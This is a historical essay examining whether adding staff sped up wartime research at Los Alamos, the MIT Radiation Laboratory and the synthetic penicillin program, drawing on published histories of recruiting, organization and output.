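Later, senior scientists were easier to find because the laboratory needed only a few, its members usually knew them, and many were anxious to come. It needed many junior scientists and skilled technicians, but secrecy prevented its recruiters from touring the universities. From November 1943 it relied on a dean at Brown University, and for several months on an official of the national roster of scientists, to look for people. Oppenheimer could not promote anyone for much of the first year because the army did not approve a salary policy until February 1944.

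The draft threatened the laboratory's existing staff, since the scientists' average age was 29. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. The laboratory could keep its youngest specialists only by letting the army draft them and assign them back through the Special Engineer Detachment. From early 1944 it also took in new graduates of the army's technical training program. These soldiers could not bring their wives to Los Alamos or nearby towns, and their barracks duties often clashed with the research groups' long, irregular hours.

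Housing limited every kind of hiring. Hawkins and colleagues call it "a constant drag" on the laboratory's efforts to get and keep enough staff. The construction workers also needed housing, and each new block of apartments put more strain on the power and water supplies. The laboratory twice had to lodge people in a national monument 14 miles away. After December 1944 the army planned no more apartment buildings, although the staff was still growing fast.

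Machinists suffered most from this. In November 1944 six teams of recruiters went looking for them, and the laboratory paid those who came without their families an extra $100 a month. It hired 219 men in November and December, but a third had left by a count in January. More than half of those who left did so ostensibly because of living conditions. The laboratory lost whatever effort it had put into finding and instructing the men who left. A second drive in February 1945 went better, because the recruiters chose more carefully and conditions on the mesa had improved.

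The size of the staff therefore depended on the town's housing as well as on how many people the work could have used, so a count of scientists at any date is not good evidence that the laboratory had as many as it wanted.

### Running the laboratory

Much of the isolation came from the decision to let the scientists talk freely to one another. The army normally protected a secret by telling each person only what their own task required. Many of the scientists had worked in other war laboratories and strongly opposed this, and the project's leaders settled on free discussion inside the fence with unusually severe restrictions on contact outside it. Free discussion made it easier to coordinate with each newcomer, though the restrictions made recruiting harder.

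Oppenheimer shared the management with a Governing Board of division leaders, the main administrative officers and the people who handled technical contacts with other organizations. The board compared the latest nuclear measurements with what the ordnance and chemistry staff were building, and set specifications for both. But for the first eight months it spent about two-thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport, salaries and morale. A request for one pickup truck reached the board, and in May 1943 it assigned the last six apartments.

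Group leaders and everyone above them met in a Coordinating Council, mainly to hear reports. A weekly colloquium was open to all staff with a scientific degree or equivalent training, and anyone who went regularly would have a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. The colloquium was the hardest of these meetings to justify on technical grounds and the most worrying for security. Hawkins and colleagues think its main value was maintaining a sense of common effort.

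Unlike the one-to-one conversations that Brooks described, a talk to 300 people also takes no more of each listener's time than a talk to 30. Speakers sometimes left out quantities or tactical details for security, but the laboratory kept the basic policy as it grew to many times its planned size.

Administration took up more of the scientists' time. Large organized research was so new that there was no profession of research administrators. Rather than hire a big office staff who did not understand research, the laboratory had the scientists do most of the administration. Hawkins and colleagues judge that this made the laboratory more united but less efficient. In the spring of 1943, a review committee recommended that Oppenheimer appoint an associate director and an administrative officer, but he could not fill either post at the time. A New York lawyer took over nontechnical administration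 in January 1944. Until then, adding a good administrator might have given the laboratory more physicist time than adding another physicist.

Contact with the rest of the Manhattan Project was much harder. Under rules set in June 1943, named representatives could exchange letters with the Chicago laboratory about the chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties of uranium and plutonium. They could not discuss bomb design or compare the plants' delivery dates with the dates when Los Alamos would need the material. Only three people at Los Alamos were to know the production estimates, and the estimates they received that summer were vague and contradictory. The Governing Board complained that it could not make a schedule and that unnecessary delays were certain. In November 1943 the army finally allowed Oppenheimer to visit the plants at Oak Ridge. A larger staff would not have helped,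 because the board would have had more people to schedule and still not known the dates.

### Work sent elsewhere

The laboratory avoided some hiring by sending work to universities. The University of Michigan worked on the radio fuze, which measures a falling bomb's height above the ground, because doing this at Los Alamos would have required a large increase in staff. A fuze suits this arrangement because its designers need to know very little about the bomb beyond the space available, the power supply and the height at which it should go off. The laboratory also paid chemists at Ohio State University to study liquid deuterium, a possible fuel for a hydrogen bomb, because it lacked the space and people to do so.

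The largest arrangement of this kind began in November 1944, when staff and facilities at Los Alamos were badly strained. A wartime rocket group at the California Institute of Technology had nearly finished its development work. The group already had skilled weapon engineers, a purchasing office, laboratories and test ranges, so Los Alamos would not have to house them. Under the code name Camel, it took on detonators, lens mold design, fuzes and drop tests of dummy bombs. When Los Alamos settled on one implosion design in the spring of 1945, Camel continued with a standby program in case that design failed.

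Distance also made the collaboration harder. In March and April 1945, four or five months after it began and about three months before the Trinity test, the two groups agreed that they did not properly understand each other's responsibilities and were exchanging too little information. They set up a liaison office at Los Alamos, teletype links and eventually a regular air service.

### The British Mission

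A few people can matter a great deal if they know something nobody else on the staff knows. Britain's resident mission, whose first members arrived in December 1943, included seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists, five explosives experts and two electronics experts. They worked in nearly all the laboratory's divisions. These 19 people amounted to less than 1 percent of the laboratory's staff in May 1945.

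Britain also sent consultants, including Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on the motion of fluids. The laboratory's own scientists were mostly nuclear physicists with no experience in this subject, and their work on implosion had become too formal and mathematical. Taylor contributed the principle that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable, so small bumps on it grow. This principle affected the design of the bomb and the theory of the jets seen in early implosion experiments. Hawkins and colleagues credit Taylor with much of the laboratory's physical understanding of implosion, and another nuclear physicist would probably not have provided it.

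The Danish physicist Niels Bohr came with the British on several long visits. He found that day-to-day problems had drawn the physicists away from studying fission itself, which made some of their predictions unreliable. He prompted new experiments and calculations that cleared up many of the open questions. Bohr was useful partly because he knew as much about fission as anyone, and partly because he had no division to run.

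No one can measure how much time these visitors saved, and Hawkins's praise is a colleague's judgment, since he was on the laboratory's staff. Their marginal return was probably still far above the average, because some of them knew exactly the fields in which the laboratory lacked expertise.

### The reorganization of August 1944

After abandoning the plutonium gun, the laboratory created two new divisions to work on implosion, mostly by moving groups it already had.

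| Division | Leader | Origin | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (Weapon Physics) | Robert Bacher | Groups from experimental physics and ordnance | Measuring implosions, initiators, electric detonators |
| X (Explosives) | George Kistiakowsky | Groups from ordnance | Lenses and other explosive parts, the firing system |
| R (Research) | Robert Wilson | The rest of experimental physics | Nuclear measurements |
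| O (Ordnance) | William Parsons | The rest of ordnance | Uranium gun, fuzes, final weapon design |
| F | Enrico Fermi | Existing groups under a newly arrived leader | Water Boiler reactor, hydrogen bomb |

The theoretical division and the chemistry and metallurgy division kept their structure, though several of their groups changed what they were doing. When work on the plutonium gun ended, the implosion program readily absorbed the chemists and physicists who were freed. Recruiters then brought in people from the other Manhattan Project laboratories, including civilian scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and technical soldiers from New York and Oak Ridge. If the staff doubled at its usual pace, about 1,100 people joined between August 1944 and May 1945. The new divisions grew to several times their original size.

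Implosion could use so many people because different groups could do much of the work at the same time. One group could cast explosive lenses while another developed detonators, which had to fire at almost the same instant all around the sphere. A third could work on the initiator, a device at the center of the bomb that releases neutrons when the plutonium is most compressed. Each group would eventually need the others' results but could start without them.

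The measurements could be split up further. G Division studied test implosions with X-rays, a betatron (an electron accelerator that produces more penetrating radiation), magnetic fields and electrical contacts. In another method, researchers placed a strong radioactive source inside a metal ball and recorded how its radiation weakened as the metal around it became denser. These methods were used in parallel, and each needed its own small team. G Division's work was well under way by early October, even though most of the division had moved into new buildings.

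The parts still had to fit together in one bomb. G and X Divisions shared equipment and sometimes people. If O Division wanted to simplify a component so that a factory could make it, G and X Divisions both had to check that it would still work. The theoretical division assigned its groups to particular experimental groups, so that experimenters knew whom to ask and theorists attended only the meetings that concerned them.

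Meetings were harder to limit at the top, and the work of coordinating a larger staff fell heavily on a few leaders, whose time was probably the hardest to replace. By mid-1944 the Governing Board had far too much to do, so Oppenheimer replaced it with an administrative board and a technical board. The technical board, which had 16 members, could not keep up either and stopped meeting. Smaller committees took over detonators, initiators, scheduling and the preparation of the weapons for combat. In March 1945 another, called the Cowpuncher Committee, began to "ride herd on" the whole implosion program. Bacher belonged to both boards and at least three of the later committees while also running G Division.

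Los Alamos roughly doubled its staff in the 11 months before the Trinity test, and this did not delay the work as Brooks's law would predict for a late project. But the implosion program was an unusual case because it was still at an early stage. Many newcomers took on tasks that nobody had been doing, and most joined early enough to become useful. Those from other Manhattan Project laboratories already knew something of the work.

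### What the newcomers did

Many of the newcomers did manufacturing work. One of the main workplaces was S Site, where an almost entirely military staff cast and shaped the explosives around the clock, six days a week. Edward Wilder, a young naval officer with an engineering degree, worked there and described it in an appendix to the volume on the town by Hawkins and colleagues. He was one of about 15 officers the Navy sent to Los Alamos in March 1944, when it broke up a unit of about 150 at Oak Ridge.

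The first buildings at S Site had no room for machine tools. Wilder remembered a man kneeling on a block of high explosive and cutting it with a handsaw while he sprayed it with a hose. The planners had underestimated how hard the job would be, and builders kept adding workshops until just before Trinity. Extra workers would have been of limited use until those workshops were ready.

Even with enough workers and buildings, the staff sometimes had to stop and diagnose a problem. At one point, castings of Baratol, the slower-burning explosive in the lenses, passed inspection but then no longer fitted the molds for the next step. Wilder and his colleagues spent many nights on the problem before they realized the material changed size after casting. Until then, a second casting crew would have produced more parts that did not fit. Once the staff understood the cause, extra workers could again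 increase output.

### Physicists or machinists

The Department of Energy's account of late 1944 describes a shortage of physicists, which suggests that another physicist would have been very valuable. Other evidence supports this. The laboratory quickly found work for the physicists it had freed from the gun program and then looked for more. The number of scientists rose every month until almost the end of the war.

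A shortage reported by the leaders of an urgent program is weak evidence about the size of the marginal return. A director whose program has the highest priority and who has little reason to economize will ask for more people as long as they add anything. The laboratory also kept a group working on the hydrogen bomb, which it did not expect to finish during the war. It shut down the liquid-deuterium work at Los Alamos in September 1944 and moved those people to other problems. If physicists had been desperately scarce, Oppenheimer might have moved the rest of the group as well, although the implosion program did not necessarily need fusion theorists.

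The payroll gives a better idea of which civilian jobs grew. The University of California, which ran the laboratory under contract, paid the civilians, while the army paid the soldiers. Between June 1944 and June 1945 the university's monthly payroll rose from about $160,000 to about $305,000. Almost all of the increase was in hourly wages, which rose from a negligible amount to about $130,000. Part of the rise in hourly wages came from moving machinists and other shop workers from monthly to hourly pay in January 1945. But if nearly all the hourly wages went to shop workers, and they had received no more than a third of the payroll in June 1944, they still account for more than half of the payroll increase.

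The staff doubled in the last year, but most of the growth was in engineering, machining and production, so it does not show what doubling the number of scientists would have done. The new engineers, machinists and production workers could have been very valuable even if more physicists would have made little difference. The research and theoretical divisions were small, but that does not prove they needed nobody else, because junior scientists were among the hardest people to find.

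The laboratory's recruiting suggests that its shops were a bottleneck. It sent out six teams to find machinists, offered the machinists extra pay, and made them one of the few groups for which it would still provide housing. A physicist who arrived in the autumn of 1944 could plan another test implosion, but someone else had to cast the explosive and machine the parts before anyone could fire it.

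## The Radiation Laboratory: thousands of staff on separable projects

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed more than 100 radar systems for aircraft, ships and ground forces. It had roughly as many scientists and engineers as Los Alamos, where everyone's work had to come together in two bombs. The Radiation Laboratory could grow very large without making any one team large, so adding people ought to have worked unusually well there.

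A radar set sends short pulses of radio waves and times the echoes to measure the distance to an aircraft or ship. In 1940 most sets used waves a meter or more long, and a narrow beam at those wavelengths required an antenna far too big for an aircraft. Microwaves, with wavelengths of about ten centimeters or less, would give a narrow beam from a small antenna, but nobody could generate them with enough power. The US Army had tried microwaves in the 1930s and reached a dead end by 1936.

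In February 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham invented the cavity magnetron, a transmitting tube. A British mission brought one to Washington that September. In American tests it produced about 15 kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimeters, while the best American tube produced about one watt. Before the magnetron arrived, adding people to the American radar program would probably not have overcome this limit on power unless one of them had happened to invent the magnetron too.

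Alfred Loomis, a lawyer turned physicist, headed the government committee that set up the laboratory. The British and American scientists gave it three projects: a radar for night fighters, a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. The laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, was a nuclear physicist, and most of his first recruits were also physicists. Many of them knew high-frequency electronics from building particle accelerators.

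### Headcount and money

The laboratory had about 20 scientists in November 1940 and about 30 in mid-December. By August 1945 it had 1,189 scientists and engineers among 3,897 employees, and 6,215 people had worked there at some point.

| Date | Scientists and engineers | Total staff | Annual rate of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | About 30 | Few others | Under $1 million |
| Early 1942 | At least 150 | About 500 | $7 million |
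| End of 1942 | At least 300 | Over 1,000 | $14 million |
| End of 1943 | At least 500 | 1,700 to 2,100 | $23–29 million |
| End of 1944 | At least 850 | 2,800 to 3,200 | $38–44 million |
| August 1945 | 1,189 | 3,897 | $48 million or more |

Only some of these figures are counts. The total for early 1942 comes from DuBridge's remark that the 3,000 people he wanted would be six times his current staff. The ranges for 1943 and 1944 interpolate between the totals before and after. The lower figure assumes steady percentage growth, and the higher one assumes a steady number of recruits per month. The estimates for scientists assume that they always made up at least 31 percent of the staff, their share in 1945.

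Published figures for the laboratory's peak staff and spending differ. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports 3,500 staff in 1945 and spending of close to $4 million a month, while the Nuclear Museum reports more than 4,000 staff and an annual budget of only $13 million. The count of 3,897 agrees with the American Institute of Physics' *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991*, which gives almost 3,900.

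The two budgets cannot both be for 1945, but they may be for different years. Lincoln Laboratory's figures imply spending of about $13,700 per employee per year. At that rate, $13 million would pay for about 950 people, roughly the Radiation Laboratory's size in late 1942. The table's spending column applies the same rate to the earlier years and gives a wartime total a little under $100 million, close to the roughly $100 million the government actually spent.

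Most of the growth followed a decision to take on more kinds of work. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, DuBridge and his colleagues concluded that the laboratory would have to help with engineering design, small-scale production, installation, training and repairs. DuBridge's estimate of 3,000 people covered all of this. Some company representatives on Loomis's committee objected that the laboratory was taking over industry's work, but the committee recommended a severalfold increase in scientists and engineers. Later recruits therefore often did jobs that the first 30 physicists had not done.

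### Shared parts and separate sets

In a radar set, a modulator supplies high-voltage pulses, a magnetron turns them into microwaves, an antenna sends the microwaves out and collects the echoes, and a receiver amplifies the echoes for display on a cathode-ray tube. At the laboratory's first meeting, on November 11, 1940, the staff divided the research among seven sections, most of them responsible for one kind of component. An eighth section had to make the components work together.

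The first complete radar set detected buildings across the river on January 4, 1941. It used separate antennas to transmit and receive, an arrangement that was impossible in an aircraft. With a single antenna, a switch has to shield the delicate receiver from the outgoing pulse, then reconnect it within microseconds to catch the echo. James Lawson, one of the few staff members with much amateur radio experience, had a working switch by January 10.

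A solution like this was useful in every later set with a single antenna. New projects could therefore raise the return on the laboratory's earlier research on components. Staff also applied ideas from one project to another. Luis Alvarez watched the gun-aiming radar follow an aircraft in August 1941 and realized that radar could also guide a pilot to a landing in bad weather. An antenna he designed for a long-range warning radar was later used in a bombing radar called Eagle.

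As the staff grew, its members disagreed about how to divide the work. The British physicist Edward Bowen proposed three independent units for ground, ship and airborne radar, each making its own components. The component researchers wanted to stay together. In March 1942 DuBridge adopted a compromise with ten divisions, some for components and others for complete systems. The system divisions depended on the component divisions for parts and told them what failed in use. There was friction between the two kinds of division, though the laboratory's historian, Henry Guerlac, thought the dependence was also a valuable source of ideas.

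A steering committee of the directors and division heads met weekly to set priorities but left the research teams to decide how to do the work. The committee grew to about 20 members, more than the technical board that failed at Los Alamos, but its job was probably easier because it did not have to fit every division's work into one weapon. A navigation team rarely had to agree on anything with a bombing radar team, so the number of pairs of people who had to coordinate grew much more slowly than the number of possible pairs.

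A project's team could remain small. The laboratory group responsible for the Loran navigation system had only 73 people. Loran let a ship or aircraft find its position by comparing the arrival times of pulses from pairs of ground stations. By the end of the war it had 70 stations covering about 30 percent of the Earth's surface.

Much of the coordination was with outsiders. British liaison officers reported on their own laboratories' work, and in July 1941 one came with instructions to turn the Radiation Laboratory's attention toward finding submarines. The Navy's liaison office grew to about 30 officers, and by early 1945 an average of 50 officers visited the laboratory each day. These visits took up staff time but gave the scientists information about the fighting that they could not otherwise get in Massachusetts.

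DuBridge's *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (1946) describes the laboratory as part of a joint effort with many British laboratories, several US Army and Navy laboratories, and many American industrial ones. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry supplied parts and exchanged technical staff with it. The laboratory's headcount therefore leaves out many people who contributed to its radar sets.

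### From a rooftop to the battlefield

The gun-aiming radar, the Army's SCR-584, is a good example of what extra scientists could and could not speed up. Earlier radars needed people to keep the antenna pointed at the target, and the laboratory's physicists wanted the set to do this by itself. They rotated the beam in a narrow cone around the direction the antenna pointed. If the target was off center, the echo grew stronger and weaker during each rotation, and motors used this signal to turn the antenna back toward the target.

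On May 31, 1941, a radar set on the roof automatically followed a small plane flying around Cambridge. The team then began fitting the equipment into a truck. Meanwhile, Bell Labs developed an electronic computer to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The two groups could work in parallel because they mainly had to agree on what signals the radar would send to the computer. Bell Labs also worked on its own radar as a backup, and British and Canadian teams developed a simpler set that they hoped to have ready in 1942.

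| Step | Dates | Approximate length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the experimental set | November 1940 to November 1941 | 12 months | Research and engineering |
| Army trials and decision to buy | Late November 1941 to April 2, 1942 | 4 months | Test schedule, which Pearl Harbor disrupted |
| First production set | April 1942 to May 1943 | 13 months | Factories |
| First use in combat, at Anzio in Italy | May 1943 to February 1944 | 9 months | Deliveries and administrative delays |

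The steps after the experimental set took about 26 of the project's 38 months. If more physicists could have shortened only the first step, the serial share was about two-thirds, and adding physicists could have made the project at most about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the first step would have saved six months.

This calculation is too pessimistic about engineers. Gross and Sampat explain that the laboratory and its sponsors had expected to hand working models to manufacturers, but this was not enough. Few companies had the right facilities and experience, and those that did were already busy with other war orders. Companies came to send engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device and prepare drawings, and then made and tested prototypes before setting up a production line. More laboratory engineers who could teach manufacturers might have shortened the 13 months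 before the first production set, though more physicists with ideas for a better radar could have lengthened them if the design had kept changing.

### Building sets by hand

The laboratory's expansion into production is the clearest evidence of time saved. Factories needed many months to prepare to make a new radar set, so in the meantime the laboratory and an associated workshop, the Research Construction Company, built small numbers by hand. Between 1943 and 1945, this kind of emergency buying supplied the Army and Navy with more than $30 million worth of equipment.

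Alvarez's long-range warning radar, known as MEW, is the best case. General Electric received an order for 100 sets in the summer of 1943 but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory agreed to build five itself. The first reached the south coast of England in January 1944 and was in use during the Normandy landings that June. The laboratory's staff thus gave the Allies this radar about a year earlier than the factory could have. This estimate relies on a forecast of the factory's deliveries, which was probably not too pessimistic, since the laboratory's five sets were the only ones available for wartime operations.

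Only part of that year was useful. One of the five sets went to Saipan, where American bombers were based, but the local commanders showed little interest in installing it, and it stayed in crates for months. In late November 1944 Japanese aircraft flew in below the existing radar coverage and began attacks that destroyed 11 bombers. The set became fully operational only on January 3, 1945, too late to help against those attacks. Building it faster would not have helped, because the delay was in installing it.

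### Small beginnings, large effects

If returns diminished as the laboratory grew, the most useful systems should come disproportionately from its early years. The dates appear to fit this.

| System | Work began | Total staff then | First operational use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR-584 gun-aiming radar | Winter of 1940–41 | Under 500 | February 1944 |
| Loran navigation | January 1941 | Under 500 | October 1942 |
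| Airborne radar for finding submarines | Spring of 1941 | Under 500 | 1942 |
| Radar-guided landing | August 1941 | Under 500 | 1943 |
| MEW long-range warning | Early 1942 | About 500 | Early 1944 |
| Project Cadillac, airborne early warning | February 1944 (full effort) | 1,800 to 2,300 (estimate) | None before Japan's surrender |

The first five systems began when the laboratory had at most about an eighth of its eventual staff. The anti-submarine radar alone might have justified the laboratory's early cost. In January and February 1942, Army aircraft without radar attacked only four German submarines in 8,000 flying hours. According to Lincoln Laboratory, submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943 combined, when aircraft with microwave radar destroyed 25 submarines. Radar was one of several reasons for the change, along with long-range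 aircraft, searchlights and better anti-submarine weapons.

The table is weak evidence of diminishing returns because early projects had more of the war left in which to be useful. The SCR-584 took 32 months to get from its first automatic tracking of an aircraft to combat. A set that reached the same stage after December 1942 and moved at the same pace would not have reached combat before the war ended, and almost three-quarters of the laboratory's growth came after that date. Someone who joined in 1944 with an idea for a new radar could hardly have affected the outcome, however good the idea was.

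The early projects also depended on the later staff. In the autumn of 1943 the Eighth Air Force began using H2X, a bombing radar that the laboratory had developed from a British design, to attack Germany through cloud. The laboratory opened a branch in England that eventually had about 100 people, most of whom went to air bases to modify and repair equipment and help crews use it. Their work made existing systems more effective rather than producing new ones. A fair comparison would credit them with some of the benefit, but there is no good way to work out how much.

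### Projects that came too late

Some later work also ran into limits that more staff could not remove. For an antenna of a given size, beam width is proportional to wavelength, so changing from 10 centimeters to 1.25 makes the beam eight times narrower. A narrower beam shows more detail, so the laboratory developed sets at 1.25 centimeters. But water vapor absorbs microwaves strongly near that wavelength, so the sets had a poor range in humid air and were of little use in the war. A larger team might have built better transmitters and receivers, but it could not have reduced the absorption. An inexpensive early measurement of absorption would have been more useful than additional engineers.

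Radars for aiming guns from aircraft did little better. Their developers could build on the SCR-584's automatic tracking, but the sets saw no significant combat. The laboratory's own review blamed overambitious designs, overworked military testers and changes in the fighting that reduced demand. It also blamed the split in responsibility between the National Defense Research Committee's radar and gunsight divisions. Adding people to either division would not have settled who was responsible. Gross and Sampat also report disputes between the two divisions over projects that combined radar and fire control. In one case the agency created a joint venture, and in another its director, Vannevar Bush, had to settle the matter himself.

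Project Cadillac, the laboratory's largest undertaking, put a radar in an aircraft and sent its picture to a ship by radio. A ship's own radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so Japanese pilots could come close by flying low. A committee of officers had recommended such a system in June 1942, but other work took priority. The Navy formally requested it in February 1944, and kamikaze attacks later that year made the problem urgent.

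Nine of the laboratory's 11 divisions contributed to the Cadillac radar project. In the summer of 1945 it took about 20 percent of the technical staff's time, equivalent to about 240 people if "technical staff" includes all the scientists and engineers. Another 160 Navy personnel also worked on it. Outside purchases for the project came to about $12 million, or 12 percent of the laboratory's five-year spending. The radar detected low-flying aircraft at roughly twice the range of the best radars on ships, but the first system was only just reaching the fleet in June 1945 and had no effect on the war.

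Cadillac is nevertheless evidence that a large laboratory could work quickly. The first production system arrived 13 months after the Navy's request, whereas the first production SCR-584 arrived about 30 months after the laboratory opened. Cadillac was also more complicated, with a one-megawatt transmitter and a link that relayed the radar picture to the ship. The comparison overstates Cadillac's speed because by 1944 the laboratory already had tested components and experienced manufacturers. Counted from the recommendation in 1942, Cadillac took 33 months. But the laboratory could hardly have put 240 scientists and engineers on one project in 1941, and if it had started Cadillac at full scale a year earlier, the Navy might well have had the system in time.

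### Why the number of systems is a poor measure

MIT News credits the laboratory with more than 100 radar systems, and some other counts put the total near 150. Dividing these totals by the staff gives only a crude rate of return, because the result depends heavily on which counts are used. With 1,189 scientists and engineers and 150 systems, it is about one system for every eight people, and with 3,897 employees and 100 systems, about one for every 39.

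Neither result means much. Peak headcount is the wrong measure of effort, because most of those people had joined late. Adding up the staff over the whole war, with the same interpolations as before, gives roughly 7,000 person-years, or between about 45 and 70 for each system. This is still an average, so it can't show how much the last thousand people added. The count also gives minor variants the same weight as Loran and Cadillac. By the autumn of 1941, for example, the laboratory had at least five projects for finding ships and submarines from the air, each for a different type of aircraft.

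Some accounts measure the laboratory's output in dollars instead. Equipment it designed made up 48 percent of the $2.8 billion the United States spent on radar, or about $1.35 billion, which is more than 13 times what the laboratory cost. This is a better measure of whether the armed forces wanted the equipment, but expensive sets and long production runs inflate it, and it too is an average. Industry would also have built some radar without the laboratory, and the fact workers and the designers of other parts deserve some of the credit.

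Even the military benefit is hard to attribute to one radar set. MEW gave fighters more warning of the V-1, the flying bomb that Germany began launching in June 1944, and Lincoln Laboratory says it effectively nullified the threat to London. But after the Army and the British moved their guns to the coast in July, the guns destroyed 1,286 flying bombs in six weeks. The SCR-584, the Bell Labs computer and proximity fuzes, which set off a shell when it came near its target, together made the guns more accurate, and another laboratory had developed the fuze. Results like these cannot show how much time each additional scientist at MIT saved.

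### The physicists' other jobs

The net benefit of adding a physicist to the laboratory also depended on what that person would otherwise have done. Gross and Sampat report that by October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the country's wartime research agency had already involved 78 percent of its top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. After that, a laboratory that wanted another leading physicist usually had to take one from another war project. It could recruit less experienced staff from among students or people in other fields. The Radiation Laboratory hired from astronomy, physiology and music, and trained many women for technical jobs as the draft took men away.

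Research groups across the government competed for people, and the leaders of the wartime agency ranked projects partly to decide who should get the best scientists. Radar, atomic fission and penicillin were near the top. Because of this competition, the net return to the country was smaller than the return to the laboratory. If a physicist saved a radar project a month but his absence delayed an equally valuable project by three weeks, the country gained only about a week.

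Some of the laboratory's most senior people left for Los Alamos. Robert Bacher, who had run the division for receiver components, left in mid-1943. Kenneth Bainbridge, head of the division for ground and ship radar, followed him and directed the Trinity test. Alvarez and Edwin McMillan also worked at both laboratories. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer asked DuBridge to help with problems at Los Alamos because of his experience at MIT.

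These transfers were probably a good use of scarce people. By mid-1943 the Army had ordered the SCR-584, Loran was operating, and the Allies had largely won the battle against submarines in the Atlantic. Los Alamos had only just opened and needed leaders. At MIT, others could take over established divisions whose teams knew their work. No obvious crisis followed when Bacher and Bainbridge left, though their departure may still have done some harm.

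Losing less famous people could also be serious. In the spring of 1944 the director of the draft in Massachusetts demanded 50 men from the laboratory, only about 2 percent of its staff. The laboratory's leaders expected this to disrupt a substantial part of its work, and Karl Compton, MIT's president, protested that morale was at an all-time low. The government let the men stay. Compton had an obvious reason to stress their importance, but young scientists who had learned microwave techniques at the laboratory were hard to replace, and 50 newcomers would have taken time to become as useful.

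### One laboratory or many contracts

Radar was an unusually centralized program. The laboratory received about 65 percent of the wartime agency's radar research money, and the rest went to other universities, research institutions and companies. For atomic fission, by contrast, the agency signed more than 100 contracts with nearly 50 contractors before the Army took over. Groups at Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago worked on different ways to produce bomb material.

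Gross and Sampat argue that the agency's programs shared certain principles but that different problems often called for different arrangements, so they do not offer the central laboratory as a model for every urgent program. In general the agency put speed and quality ahead of cost and preferred contractors who needed the fewest new staff and facilities. MIT got the radar laboratory because it already had a few microwave specialists, could attract more, and was close to the ocean and an airport for tests. Gross and Sampat also warn that much of the history comes from participants who had their own views on postwar science policy, so praise for the laboratory's organization needs some caution.

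The case for a single radar laboratory is still fairly strong. The radar projects used similar parts, and a group that had solved a problem could explain the solution to others in the building. If the groups had worked under separate contracts in different divisions of the agency, security rules would have limited what they could share, and some would probably have developed the same component independently. The fission groups had less to gain from sharing a building because they were trying different methods.

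The radar program also moved work out of the laboratory when it was distinct enough. A group studying how to detect and jam enemy radar began in the laboratory's space under the engineer Frederick Terman. It had different aims and stricter secrecy. In July 1942 it moved to Harvard, two miles away, where it grew to about 800 people. The two laboratories stayed in close contact, but DuBridge no longer had to manage both.

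## Synthetic penicillin: many chemists and no usable process

About as many British and American chemists tried to synthesize penicillin as there were scientists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory, but the chemists had no method for the most important step and did not find one during the war. The Radiation Laboratory had a working method once the British had brought the magnetron to America, and it could use more people to apply it.

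Penicillin is a bacteria-killing drug produced by a mold. Alexander Fleming discovered it in London in 1928, and in 1940 a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain reported that it protected infected mice. Florey could not persuade British companies to produce it in quantity, so he went to the United States for help in July 1941. There he met A. N. Richards, who chaired the medical branch of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Richards backed two approaches. In fermentation, companies would grow the mold on a large scale and extract the penicillin from the surrounding liquid. In synthesis, chemists would work out the molecule's structure and build it from simpler chemicals.

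According to *Antibacterial Warfare* (Short, 2021), doubts about fermentation led Richards to start the synthesis program. The mold made very little penicillin, and impurities in the extracts varied from batch to batch. A gram of crude material cost at least $100 and was only about 5 percent penicillin. Chemists in both countries also expected to synthesize penicillin fairly soon.

### The size of the program

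Histories usually say that more than a thousand chemists in 39 laboratories worked on synthetic penicillin. *UM Does Big Things*, a website on the history of the University of Michigan, gives both figures. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann 1983) cites John Sheehan for the figure of at least a thousand chemists. Sheehan had worked at the drug company Merck and published the figure in 1981, so it is probably a participant's estimate rather than a count.

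The number of laboratories depends on which ones are counted. Mailer and Mason, in *Penicillin*, place all 39 in the United States by 1941, which is hard to believe. When the American government organized the work in late 1943, it chose nine companies, two universities and a Department of Agriculture laboratory. The official account, *Chemistry of Penicillin* (Clarke, 1949), has more than 60 authors and covers 23 laboratories in both countries. The figure of 39 may include every laboratory that took any part.

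The cost is harder to establish because the companies paid for most of their own research. Gross and Sampat report that the government gave the companies token, unfunded contracts, mainly so that they could license each other's patents and exchange results. At the Radiation Laboratory's spending per employee, a thousand chemists would have cost about $14 million a year. The true figure was probably lower, because the Radiation Laboratory's spending included radar sets, which the chemists did not need.

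British chemists sent progress reports to a committee of the Medical Research Council or to a conference of penicillin producers, and American chemists sent theirs to Richards's committee. The American companies had wanted protection for their patents and from antitrust prosecution before they would cooperate fully. The head of the War Production Board signed an agreement covering both on December 7, 1943, about two years after Richards started the program. Some companies had probably repeated each other's work before then, and Gross and Sampat list poor communication between the British and American programs among the reasons for the failure. But duplication was probably not the main obstacle, because the chemists still did not find a usable process in two more years under the new arrangements.

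### The dispute over the structure

Chemists of the 1940s usually worked out a molecule's structure by breaking it into pieces, identifying the pieces and inferring how they had fitted together. This was slow for penicillin because they had little of it, and much of that was impure. *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* (Scientific American, December 1943) explained that chemists could not yet synthesize penicillin because nobody knew what it was made of.

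Some early mistakes came from relying on the same publications. In 1943 the Oxford chemists described penicillamine, a fragment they obtained by breaking down penicillin. One of their tests indicated that it contained sulfur, but they left sulfur out of both formulas they proposed. Swann suggests that they, like the chemists at the American company Squibb, had accepted earlier reports that penicillin contained none. A Squibb chemist eventually found the sulfur. Ten more laboratories relying on those reports would probably have made the same mistake.

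The British and Americans also did not realize at first that they were analyzing different substances. Their molds produced penicillins with the same core but different side chains, the groups of atoms attached to the core, so the British and American results did not match.

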